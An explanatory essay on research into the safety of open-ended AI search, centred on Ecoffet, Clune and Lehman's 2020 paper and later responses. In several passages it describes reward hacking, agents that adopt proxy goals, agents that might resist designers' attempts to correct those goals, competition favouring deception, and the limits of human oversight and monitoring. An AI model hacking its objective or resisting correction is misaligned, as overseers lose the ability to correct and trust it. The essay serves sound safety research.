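# Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman on control and creativity in open-ended AI

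## What open-ended search is and why its safety became a question

Open-ended search uses computers to keep producing new and varied results without one fixed target. Its model is biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without a final design. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems, have tried for decades to write programs that do the same. In the late 2010s, some machine-learning researchers took up the idea, hoping it might one day produce better AI systems than people can design by hand. The products of an open-ended search, called artifacts, can be agents, programs or the environments in which agents learn.

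Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether people can steer open-ended search well enough to keep its products safe. They did the work at Uber AI, posted a preprint on 12 June 2020, and published the final version in the proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life (ALIFE 2020), held online from 13 to 18 July (MIT Press, pages 27–35). They offered few confident recommendations and left open whether anyone can resolve the tension between creativity and control. In 2025, the position paper *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* still described the risks as underexplored.

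### Searching with and without a target

Most machine learning is directed search. A researcher writes an objective function, a formula that scores how well a candidate does the job, and an optimizer adjusts the candidate to raise the score. Training an image classifier for accuracy is one example. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions, such as a simulated world and a rule for which candidates reproduce, and sees what comes out. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of Tierra, a 1991 system in which self-copying programs evolve in a shared computer memory. Its designer wrote the first program by hand, and evolution then produced parasites and, later, parasites that lived off those parasites.

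Many evolutionary algorithms are directed searches rather than open-ended ones, because they have a fixed objective, called a fitness function. Kenneth Stanley, Lehman and a co-author remarked in *Open-endedness*, a 2017 essay published by O'Reilly, that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days and then settle on a solution or get stuck. An open-ended search can also use the gradient-based training common in machine learning. Ecoffet and colleagues call a search open-ended whatever mechanism it uses, and they do not use the formal definitions of open-endedness that later writers proposed.

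The practical case for dropping the target rests on a problem that evolutionary-computation researchers call deception, in which a score that rises as a candidate gets nearer the goal can lead the search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers directly apart does not free them. Escape begins with pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards, so an optimizer that rewards only visible progress would discard that step. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones, and they argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify its stepping stones in advance.

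### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to reward candidates for being different from everything seen before. They tested this on a simulated robot that has to cross a maze within a time limit, with a small neural network as its controller. Novelty search repeats four steps:

1. Run each robot in the current population and record its behaviour, which in this experiment is simply the point where it ends up.
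2. Score the robot by the average distance between its behaviour and the *k* most similar behaviours, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier ones. In symbols, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x.
3. Add the robot to the archive if its score passes a threshold.
4. Let the highest scorers reproduce, with random changes, and start again.

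A robot's score does not depend on its distance to the exit. The experimenters check whether a robot has reached the exit only to know when to stop.

In a hard maze with dead ends close to the exit, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. The same evolutionary algorithm succeeded in only 3 of 40 when it rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, about as well as picking parents at random, which succeeded in 4. Rewarding closeness to the exit usually failed because robots piled up in the dead ends, where they scored well for being near it. Under novelty search, a dead end stops earning a good score once a few robots have been there, so robots have to go somewhere else to score well.

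The result depends on the walls, though. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. With unlimited room outside, a robot can always end up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. The result also depends on what the designer counts as a difference. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only how far each robot finished from the exit, robots in separate parts of the maze could count as the same, and the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. So the designer of a novelty search has a good deal of influence over the conditions of the search, but hardly any over which robots it finds.

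### MAP-Elites

Novelty search ignores quality. Mouret and Clune (2015) reintroduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* with an algorithm that compares the quality of candidates only with others of the same kind. They called it MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, with one cell for tall heavy robots, another for tall light ones, and so on.

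The algorithm starts by generating some random designs, measuring them and placing each in its cell. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell for that height and weight is empty, the algorithm places the copy there. Otherwise, it keeps the faster of the two designs. A slow design therefore survives as long as it is the fastest of its type, and its descendants may end up in a different part of the grid.

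Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, using both to evolve neural networks that detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" has an object on both its left and right halves. With the same number of evaluations, over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites produced better networks, even when only the best network from each run was compared. They attributed this to deception in the task. When they traced the ancestry of four of the best networks, the lines often passed through distant regions of the grid. They published the work as a preliminary draft and said they would redo every experiment, so the size of the advantage deserves less weight than the mechanism. The indirect ancestry has better support because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had found the same thing when evolving images.

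### POET

Both of these methods leave the task itself unchanged. A maze has only so many places to end up in, and a grid has only so many cells. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks evolve together with the agents that solve them. Clune and Stanley were the senior authors. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, each under the control of a neural network, and the tasks are obstacle courses made of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then keeps cycling through three tasks:

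1. **New courses.** POET makes random changes to courses whose walkers already score at least 200 points. It keeps a new course only if the walker paired with it scores between 50 and 300, which rules out the hopeless and the trivial, and it gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. When there are too many courses (the limit in the main experiment was 20), the oldest drop out.
2. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own course. The optimizer tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored better.
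3. **Transfer.** At intervals POET tries walkers out on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, the visitor's network replaces the resident's.

The training step is ordinary directed search, with points for moving forward and a 100-point penalty for falling over. The process as a whole is open-ended because no one decides in advance which courses the walkers will train on.

Transferring walkers between courses can improve them in ways a person would be unlikely to plan. On the original flat course, one walker had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, which worked well enough that small adjustments did not improve it. At iteration 400, POET produced a course with small stumps and moved the crouching walker there. It kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course,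 where further training brought its score to 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the original walker for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it stayed in its crouch and reached 309.

Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimizer. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where success requires 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze at the first serious obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for a fall. A fairer comparison used a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards the target course, with as much computation as POET had used. The curriculum often solved the easiest of the three grades of course they tested, but failed on the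 harder two. POET also needed transfer, and solved no course of the hardest grade in three runs without it.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because POET had already solved every test course. They show that an open-ended search can find solutions that direct optimization misses, but not that it would reach a target chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues say POET cannot guarantee. The first version was also not endless in practice, because a course was defined by little more than a few numbers for obstacle size and roughness, each with a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledged that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization.

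### How safety came into it

A walker that freezes in front of a gap harms no one, but Ecoffet and colleagues saw two developments that could make failures more harmful. AI was starting to be used to make decisions about loans and parole and to control robots, where mistakes can hurt people. Researchers were also automating more of their own work, including the design of neural networks and learning algorithms. Taken to its limit, that trend would lead to a search that runs its own AI research programme. Ecoffet and colleagues thought such a search would have to be open-ended, because no one can tell early on which ideas will succeed.

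Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe what might go wrong using a scheme that Ortega and Maini published in 2018 on the safety research blog of the AI company DeepMind. It sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories, so the scheme is not specific to open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

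A specification problem is a gap between what the designer wants and what the system optimizes. Suppose the vacuum earns reward for each bit of dirt it collects. It might learn to puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever, earning a high score while the floor stays dirty. This is objective hacking, which most of the literature calls "reward hacking". The frozen walkers failed differently, because the optimizer had got stuck and their scores were bad too. A better optimizer would have helped them, but it would only make the vacuum puncture its bag sooner.

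Robustness problems arise when conditions change. The vacuum may behave perfectly in training, then knock over the first vase it encounters because it has learned nothing about fragile objects. Even a vacuum that cleans well in every test can have assurance problems, which arise when the people in charge cannot understand how it decides what to do or cannot switch it off easily and safely when something goes wrong.

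The scheme was designed for AI in general. Two earlier papers, both from 2019 and each by one of the three authors, had begun to examine what is special about systems that emerge from a search. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) set out a route to general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people or more so. Clune wrote that most researchers were trying to discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and would still have to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn the architecture and the learning algorithm and generate its own training environments. POET was an early step towards generating environments. An AI-GA need not be open-ended, since it could stop once it had produced an AI that passed some test, but Clune regarded work on AI-GAs and work on open-ended search as closely related.

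Clune favoured this route but also thought it the more dangerous one. The designer has less control than someone who builds an AI piece by piece, so the resulting AI's values are less likely to match human values. The most effective conditions might also be the most dangerous. If fierce competition between agents speeds up progress, as it may have done in nature, it could also favour violence and deception, and a researcher might create such incentives without noticing. Success could also come suddenly, once the right ingredients were combined with enough computing power. Clune added that a generated system would probably be harder to understand than a hand-built one, but allowed that large hand-built networks might be so opaque that the difference would hardly matter. Clune based these arguments on an analogy with evolution and the known tendency of optimizers to produce results their designers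 didn't expect, not on experiments. Clune concluded that AI-GAs needed safety research of their own.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, stayed closer to existing practice. Lehman took five problems from an influential 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues and showed how each arises when evolution designs the controller of an office-cleaning robot:

- harmful side effects
- objective hacking
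- the high cost of careful human feedback
- dangerous mistakes during learning
- situations that training did not cover

Objective hacking was already familiar to researchers who evolve things in simulation. When Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for moving forward, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled forward. Lehman noted that researchers tend to patch such failures and leave them out of the published paper. Their simulated worlds also contain little that a robot could damage, so the field had rarely had to think about harm.

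These were mostly problems of evolution working towards a stated goal. In the discussion, Lehman also asked whether a search that diverges in many directions brings different dangers from one that optimizes an explicit objective. Lehman had no answer, but added that if existing safety agendas did not fit divergent searches, someone would need to write new ones, a task the 2020 paper tried to begin.

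## The authors' argument that creative search is hard to steer

Most machine learning safety researchers work from the top down, choosing a goal and trying to make a system pursue it. Ecoffet and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a designer who only sets up conditions can do the same. Anything the designer can write into the search may be far from what they want, and complex systems are hard to predict.

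### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues divide the goals at work in a search into three levels:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, such as a solution to a practical problem or a general AI. It includes safety even if nobody spells that out, since someone who wants a general AI presumably wants one that does no harm.
- **Explicit incentives** are the selection pressure or reward actually written into the search. For an image classifier this is usually accuracy. In Tierra it is survival and self-copying.
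- **Agent incentives** are whatever an agent that comes out of the search pursues for itself.

In directed search, the designer usually translates an ideal objective into an explicit incentive. The translation can be bad, as with the vacuum cleaner's reward, but the designer at least knows what the reward is supposed to represent.

In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess by the designer that certain creative forces, such as competition or a reward for novelty, will produce the wanted result somewhere among many others. Someone who hopes to reach general AI by imitating biological evolution wants intelligence but rewards organisms for surviving and reproducing. Whether that incentive favours intelligence depends on the environment. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that cleverer animals may need more energy and take longer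 to mature, and that in a very deadly environment they die before they benefit from what they learn. The same incentive could therefore produce clever animals in one simulated world and only fast breeders in another.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the designer's control as indirect, which makes mistakes harder to correct as well as to foresee. If a classifier confuses cats with dogs, its designer can add more pictures of both. But when a simulated ecology produces violent agents, the designer has to work out which rules favored violence, and changing those rules will affect everything else in the simulation.

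The gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives also exists in directed search. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted this part of their scheme from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about machine learning in general. In one of that paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so the reward cannot separate the two goals. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent might skilfully make its way to some other red object. After training, the agent's behaviour no longer depends on the reward but on whichever goal it ended up with.

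But not everything a search produces has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without pursuing any goal, and that image classifiers are generally like bottle caps in this way. Ecoffet and colleagues likewise apply the idea of agent incentives to agents that can learn. POET's walkers, whose networks just turn sensor readings into leg movements, have agent incentives only in a loose sense.

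The two gaps matter more together. In directed search with a well-chosen reward, an agent that fully adopted the reward as its own goal would do roughly what the designer wanted, but an agent that fully adopted the incentives of open-ended search might not. Nobody looking for beneficial AI wants an agent devoted entirely to surviving and reproducing, even if that is exactly what the search rewards.

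### Unpredictability and its limits

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that designers may be unable to predict where a set of rules leads, which makes indirect control more of a problem. An open-ended search is a complex system, in which small changes at the start can lead to a different kind of outcome. Species evolve in response to one another, so a change to one alters the pressures on the rest. A trait that evolved for one use may later serve another, which biologists call exaptation. What a search can reach next also depends on what it has already found. As a small example, POET's crouching walker improved on flat ground only after a detour among stumps.

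Ecoffet and colleagues also see hope in higher-level regularities that may exist in the form of attractors, which are outcomes that a system tends towards from many different starting points. If cooperative agents were an attractor under certain conditions, a designer could set up those conditions without predicting every step. An attractor could be unwelcome, but the designer would at least know what to expect. Biologists have no simple answer to how far evolution would repeat itself if it started again, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave it to further research to find out whether usable attractors exist.

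A search can have some predictable limits even when its details are unpredictable. For example, POET's minimum score for new courses guaranteed that it would never admit a hopelessly hard one. A similar check works for any property that a designer can measure before letting a product into the search. But safety is much harder to measure than a score on an obstacle course, especially in an agent that may behave differently when its circumstances change.

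### Biological evolution as a case study

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate how the three levels can differ by supposing that biological evolution's ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, does not seem to include that aim. Yet evolution produced human intelligence, which engineers in 2020 could not replicate.

People pursue something different again. Hunger and sexual desire are proxies, goals that used to go together with surviving and reproducing. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, explains why evolution worked through proxies. An ancestral animal could not foresee that eating fatty food now would get its young through the winter, but it would eat the food anyway if its brain made fat taste good. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they used planning to get more of what they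 already found rewarding. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so people could hardly have been pursuing it.

Proxies can fail when the environment changes. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, and that birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. In the DeepMind scheme, these failures are robustness problems.

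Ecoffet and colleagues nonetheless think the divergence has done a great deal of good. Reason spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but it also lets them ask where their desires come from and whether to act on them. They have used it to build cultures and institutions that pursue justice, knowledge and spiritual life. A society that ruthlessly optimized itself for reproduction would cut most of this as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people went beyond the incentives of the evolutionary search that produced them.

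Some writers doubt that people have departed far from those incentives. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, scoring more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species on something like the number of copies of their genes. Critics replied in the comments that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever the total. One described a gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more but the whole species breed slightly less, which would spread even if it drove the species to extinction. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that it is technically incorrect to say that evolution optimized humans for fitness.

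The case study can still hold despite this dispute, because it requires only that people do not direct all their efforts at reproducing, and Cannell accepts that people have other motives. But the dispute shows how hard it can be to identify the incentives of an open-ended search, even in the example people know best. In a computer, the rule for reproduction is written in the code, but the designer may still have to discover which behaviour it favours, as in Tierra, where the rule favoured parasites.

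### Why a departure might be welcome

This view of human history fits poorly with much of AI safety, where researchers try to specify a goal that reflects human interests and get the agent to adopt it. One motive is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012 and Stuart Armstrong defended in 2013. According to the thesis, an agent's abilities and goals can vary independently, so a very capable agent can have a worthless goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand that paperclips are trivial and still use up the planet to make them. Anyone who worries about such a machine will want its goal to be right in every detail. Ecoffet and colleagues grant that the thesis has relatively strong philosophical support.

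In open-ended search, though, the explicit incentive is meant to drive invention, not to describe a good outcome. An agent that pursued survival and reproduction as rigidly as the paperclip maximizer pursues its goal would be dangerous for much the same reason. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may want agents to go beyond the incentives of the search, and conclude that open-ended search "may fundamentally be in tension" with top-down safety.

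Safety researchers do not want an agent to follow a bad objective faithfully, so the tension between control and creativity is narrower than it may seem. Hubinger and colleagues separate outer alignment, which means making the written objective match what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which means making the agent's own goal match the written objective. They argue that programmers will need both if training may produce agents with goals of their own. The designer of an open-ended search cannot get outer alignment in the usual way, because making the ideal objective the target would turn the search back into a directed one, with its dead ends. Without outer alignment, inner alignment would only make the agent's goal match the wrong objective.

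### Where the departure leads

The weak point in the case study is that the people who approve of the departure are the ones who departed, so they judge it by the values they ended up with. Yudkowsky also approves, but adds "though I'm a human who says so". The designer of a search is in evolution's position, and needs the agents to move towards the designer's values rather than values the agents will later endorse.

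In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) takes the same facts as a warning. Soares argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include genetic fitness. Most people love their children, which looks close to caring about fitness, but they would probably still love them if the children gave up their genes for silicon. Soares would also refuse an offer to replace the enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a more efficient way of finding safe places with plenty of food. An agent with a similar attachment to its own proxies might resist a designer who tried to correct them.

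In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev gives humans a set of innate drives, such as a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa and leaves. Ev returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Byrnes argues that Ev would certainly be surprised, but that whether Ev would be pleased depends on Ev's original aim, and many aims could have led to the same design. The story shows that Ecoffet and colleagues made a convenient choice in their case study when they gave evolution the aim of beneficial intelligence, already knowing the result. If they had given it the aim of producing devoted reproducers, the same history would count as a failure.

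Something would have to send the departure in the right direction. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one candidate, moral realism, which is the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and even if it is true, it might not be enough. An agent might work out what is right and have no inclination to do it, just as the paperclip machine can recognize that its goal is trivial and still pursue it.

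Social life is another candidate. An agent has a reason to be honest and cooperative if others will deal with it only when they trust it, as was true of human ancestors. Soares calls this hope wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another time. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives part of that argument. It claims that love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that were present in human evolution but are absent when an AI learns from human text and synthetic problems. The objection is weaker for open-ended search, which could in principle supply some of the missing features, but the designer would first have to know which ones mattered.

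### How much one case can show

Evolution is also a single case, and a selection effect makes it especially hard to learn from. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. They think other evidence, such as abilities that evolved several times independently, partly overcomes this problem, but that evidence concerns intelligence. To find out how often evolution leads to good values, biologists would want at least one other species that reflects on its own morality, and they don't have one.

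Even a clear lesson from evolution might not carry over to computers. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training, partly because nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, while selection changes the next generation only slightly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to the 2025 book, compares training for a particular task to selective breeding rather than to natural selection. Both criticisms apply less to open-ended search, which researchers deliberately modelled on evolution, but the likeness is partial, since POET, for instance, keeps what its walkers have learned.

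A bigger difference is that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas the designer of a search can test its agents, inspect them and stop the run. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give high confidence, because an agent that keeps learning will meet situations the tests didn't include, but takes continuing supervision more seriously. If that is right, the degree of indirectness is partly the designer's choice. Closer supervision reduces it, but requires human labour and may also limit the creativity that made the search worth running.

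### Two societies and a regulator

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they can tell one another. The agency would probably hold back even the technology it wants, because it cannot tell in advance which lines of research will lead there. The free society would probably discover more, but its discoveries might include better biological or nuclear weapons, which it would also publish. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend neither arrangement and argue that it is unclear how to design a system of innovation that brings the most benefit for the least risk.

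Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules under which firms compete but does not decide what each firm makes. The results often surprise regulators, but they have some control because they can ban a product or change a rule that has gone wrong. The people who run firms also share many of the regulators' values and have reason to fear the law. The designer of a search cannot count on the agents it produces to share the designer's values or to have any reason to fear the law.

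The argument gives good reason to think that designers have less control over what a search produces when they set its conditions than when they set its target, and that an agent would not be safe just because it followed the search's incentives. Shah (2020), in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, accepts that the problems are harder but doubts that they are different in kind. How much harder they are depends on how regular open-ended searches turn out to be and how much creativity is lost for a given amount of control. The argument doesn't answer either question, but designers can investigate both in a way that no regulator can, by restoring a search from a saved copy and rerunning it under different rules.

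## Where later writers agree and disagree with the paper

Later writers disagree about whether open-ended search creates safety problems of its own or only makes familiar ones harder. If it only makes familiar ones harder, researchers can go on improving the methods they already have, but some of those methods may not help with new problems. Later writers also disagree about whether creativity and control are really opposed.

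### Harder, or different in kind

Shah wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #115* that making open-ended search safe would take much the same work as making deep reinforcement learning safe. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and Shah had in mind a future in which this method leads to general AI. Many of the paper's research proposals, such as better benchmarks and keeping a person in the loop, were already familiar to safety researchers. Shah was most enthusiastic about studying how an environment shapes the agents it produces, such as what kind of environment makes them averse to risk, and wanted this studied for deep reinforcement learning too.

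Ecoffet and colleagues are closer to this view than they may seem. They write that open-ended search involves several levels of optimization in a way that "qualitatively differs" from directed search, and they expect some of its safety problems to need new approaches. But they conclude from indirectness only that the safety problems "may be more challenging", which Shah accepts.

To show that open-ended search differs in kind from deep reinforcement learning, someone would have to find a safety problem that even the most advanced deep reinforcement learning does not have, or a solution that works there but fails in open-ended search. The indirectness of open-ended search suggests that guaranteed inner alignment would be such a solution. With that guarantee, the designer of a deep reinforcement learning system would only have to write a good reward, which is a hard but clear task. In open-ended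 search, the same guarantee would tie agents to the wrong objective.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because researchers in deep reinforcement learning also use rewards that they would not want an agent to value for their own sake, such as the bonus some add for reaching unfamiliar situations, to make the agent explore. Methods that do not depend on the reward, such as testing an agent or examining its internal workings, could help with both kinds of system. Shah therefore seems right that the problems are much the same, but at least one possible solution would not carry over.

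### Open-endedness for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from a different idea of what an open-ended system is. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind. They call a system open-ended if its artifacts are both novel and learnable for an observer, who tries to predict each artifact from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, a measure of how wrong the observer is about artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The conditions are:

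- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon knows all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

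Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse would learn nothing from it and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can cope with every terrain it can generate. They put the limit for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns from a huge range of generated tasks, at about a month of training.

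This definition does not match the 2020 paper's distinction between open-ended and directed search. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But its designers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning, so it is a directed search in the 2020 paper's terms. A simulated ecology that kept producing creatures nobody could make sense of might be open-ended for Ecoffet and colleagues, but would not meet Hughes and colleagues' definition.

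The definition also changes the relationship between creativity and control. Hughes and colleagues argue that once a system's artifacts become too complex for people to follow, people can no longer oversee it. They also stop learning from it, so for them it is no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues add that without direction, a system with all of mathematics or all proteins to explore may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They therefore treat understanding and direction as "minimum specifications" for any system worth building, and want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem".

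Ecoffet and colleagues worry that control will reduce creativity. Hughes and colleagues point out that creativity may be worthless without any control. Both can be true, since a little steering may make a search more useful and a lot may stop it from discovering much. Hughes and colleagues say that how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem, and they consider it harder than directing a single reinforcement learning agent.

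Hughes and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that an incomprehensible system would be useless. Their argument is partly a matter of definition, and a system that no longer counts as open-ended for people can still keep running. They note that a superhuman AI with a better memory might find its own output open-ended after people had lost track, and they give human observers priority for that reason. Developers may not always give people that priority. A company could make money from a drug that works even if nobody can explain why, so the wish for a useful product will not always lead to an understandable one.

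### From unpredictable to unsafe

Ivaxi Sheth and four co-authors, from Microsoft and the CISPA research centre in Germany, adopt this definition and draw a more worrying conclusion from it. They first published their position paper in February 2025 as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They thank Lehman for discussing the paper with them, so their work is not entirely independent of the 2020 authors.

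Sheth and colleagues assume that a larger loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a lower probability. Novelty then implies that any forecast made at time t will always be followed by an artifact that it made less likely. They infer that it is hard to tell in advance whether the search will stay safe. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous new virus. In reinforcement learning, the reward at least gives some idea of what a trained agent will do, but they see no equivalent in open-ended search.

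However, the observer in the novelty condition stopped learning at time t. A person who keeps watching will do better, but the conditions do not determine how much better. Each formula in the table satisfies both conditions (counting t and T from 1), but the formulas have very different consequences for someone who has seen every artifact except the next.

| Loss ℓ(t, T) | Loss on the next artifact, ℓ(T − 1, T) |
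|---|---|
| 1 − t/T | 1/T, which shrinks towards zero |
| T − t | 1, which never changes |
| T(T − t) | T, which grows without limit |

An attentive observer eventually predicts the next artifact almost perfectly with the formula in the top row, but does worse and worse with the one in the bottom row. So knowing that a system is open-ended isn't enough to tell whether human oversight can keep up with it.

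Neither condition, novelty or learnability, refers to harm either. Go professionals could not predict many of AlphaGo's moves, but anyone could predict that the moves would be harmless. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features of an artifact matter, so a stream of melodies might be endlessly novel to a musician but predictable to a safety inspector who checks only whether they could hurt anyone. To infer that harm becomes harder to foresee, one must also assume that the search keeps producing harmful novelty. That is easy to believe of a search for new viruses, but the reason is biological and doesn't come from the definition. In the 2026 version of the paper, Sheth and colleagues recognize this gap. They define harm and risk separately and say that alignment failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

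Their argument gives good reason to distrust a single safety check at the start, because a forecast becomes less useful as the search moves on. Sheth and colleagues add that the system's goals may change too, which would make earlier tests of them out of date. They therefore define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks as they arise. A list of errors could not define it, because nobody can list the errors of an artifact that does not exist yet. They also warn that components that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For instance, competition might force agents with no goal of hurting anyone to do so.

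*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* states in its abstract that the challenges of open-ended AI "differ qualitatively" from those of static models or models built for a limited task. This does not directly answer Shah, who was comparing open-ended search with deep reinforcement learning as routes to general AI. The deep reinforcement learning route might also involve agents that keep learning and compete with one another. In the 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues write that a traditional system's goals remain static. Yet they call any system that is not open-ended traditional, even one that continually adapts. Such a system could pass a safety test and change afterwards, so open-ended search is not the only approach whose safety tests can go out of date.

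### Speed, novelty and safety

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control. Sheth and colleagues add speed, the rate at which a system generates new artifacts. They argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that designers have to choose which one to limit based on the application. They would put safety first in drug discovery, but accept less of it in games or art, where mistakes usually do less damage, in return for fast and varied output.

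Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman support this "impossible triangle" with examples, not a proof or measurements, and some of the examples fit it poorly. They say that safety limits both speed and novelty in drug discovery. They also say that self-driving cars need speed more than novelty, but a car needs to react quickly, not to produce new artifacts quickly.

A simpler reason to expect a trade-off is that checking takes time. If someone has to approve each artifact before the search can use it, the search can go no faster than that person can inspect them, and unfamiliar artifacts probably take longer. How much this slows the search depends on how good the inspection is. Sheth and colleagues suggest using a monitor that needs few resources to look at everything and pass doubtful cases to one that needs more, which could make a search faster without making it less safe. They also suggest limiting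 how complex artifacts may become so that people can still understand them, which would protect safety but reduce novelty.

One of three objections Sheth and colleagues discuss is that too much caution will hold the field back and stifle creativity. They accept that safety work may slow progress, but argue that a search with some areas closed off can still explore the rest freely. This is true only up to a point. In a deceptive problem, the route to a good and harmless result may pass through an area that looked unsafe, and closing off that area would block the route. Similarly, POET's walker had to stumble over stumps before it could walk better on flat ground.

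Another objection is that current systems are too weak to do much damage, so safety work can wait. Sheth and colleagues reply that developers should build safety in from the beginning, before harm occurs. The last objection is that open-ended systems are impossible to control, which would make safety measures pointless. This objection is awkward for Sheth and colleagues because they themselves refer to the "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability" of such systems. Their best answer is that fixed rules can prevent some failures, though they cannot cover every unsafe behaviour. Partial control is worth having, but if it is possible, "uncontrollability" is too strong a word. Ecoffet and colleagues were more careful, since they left open how much control is possible.

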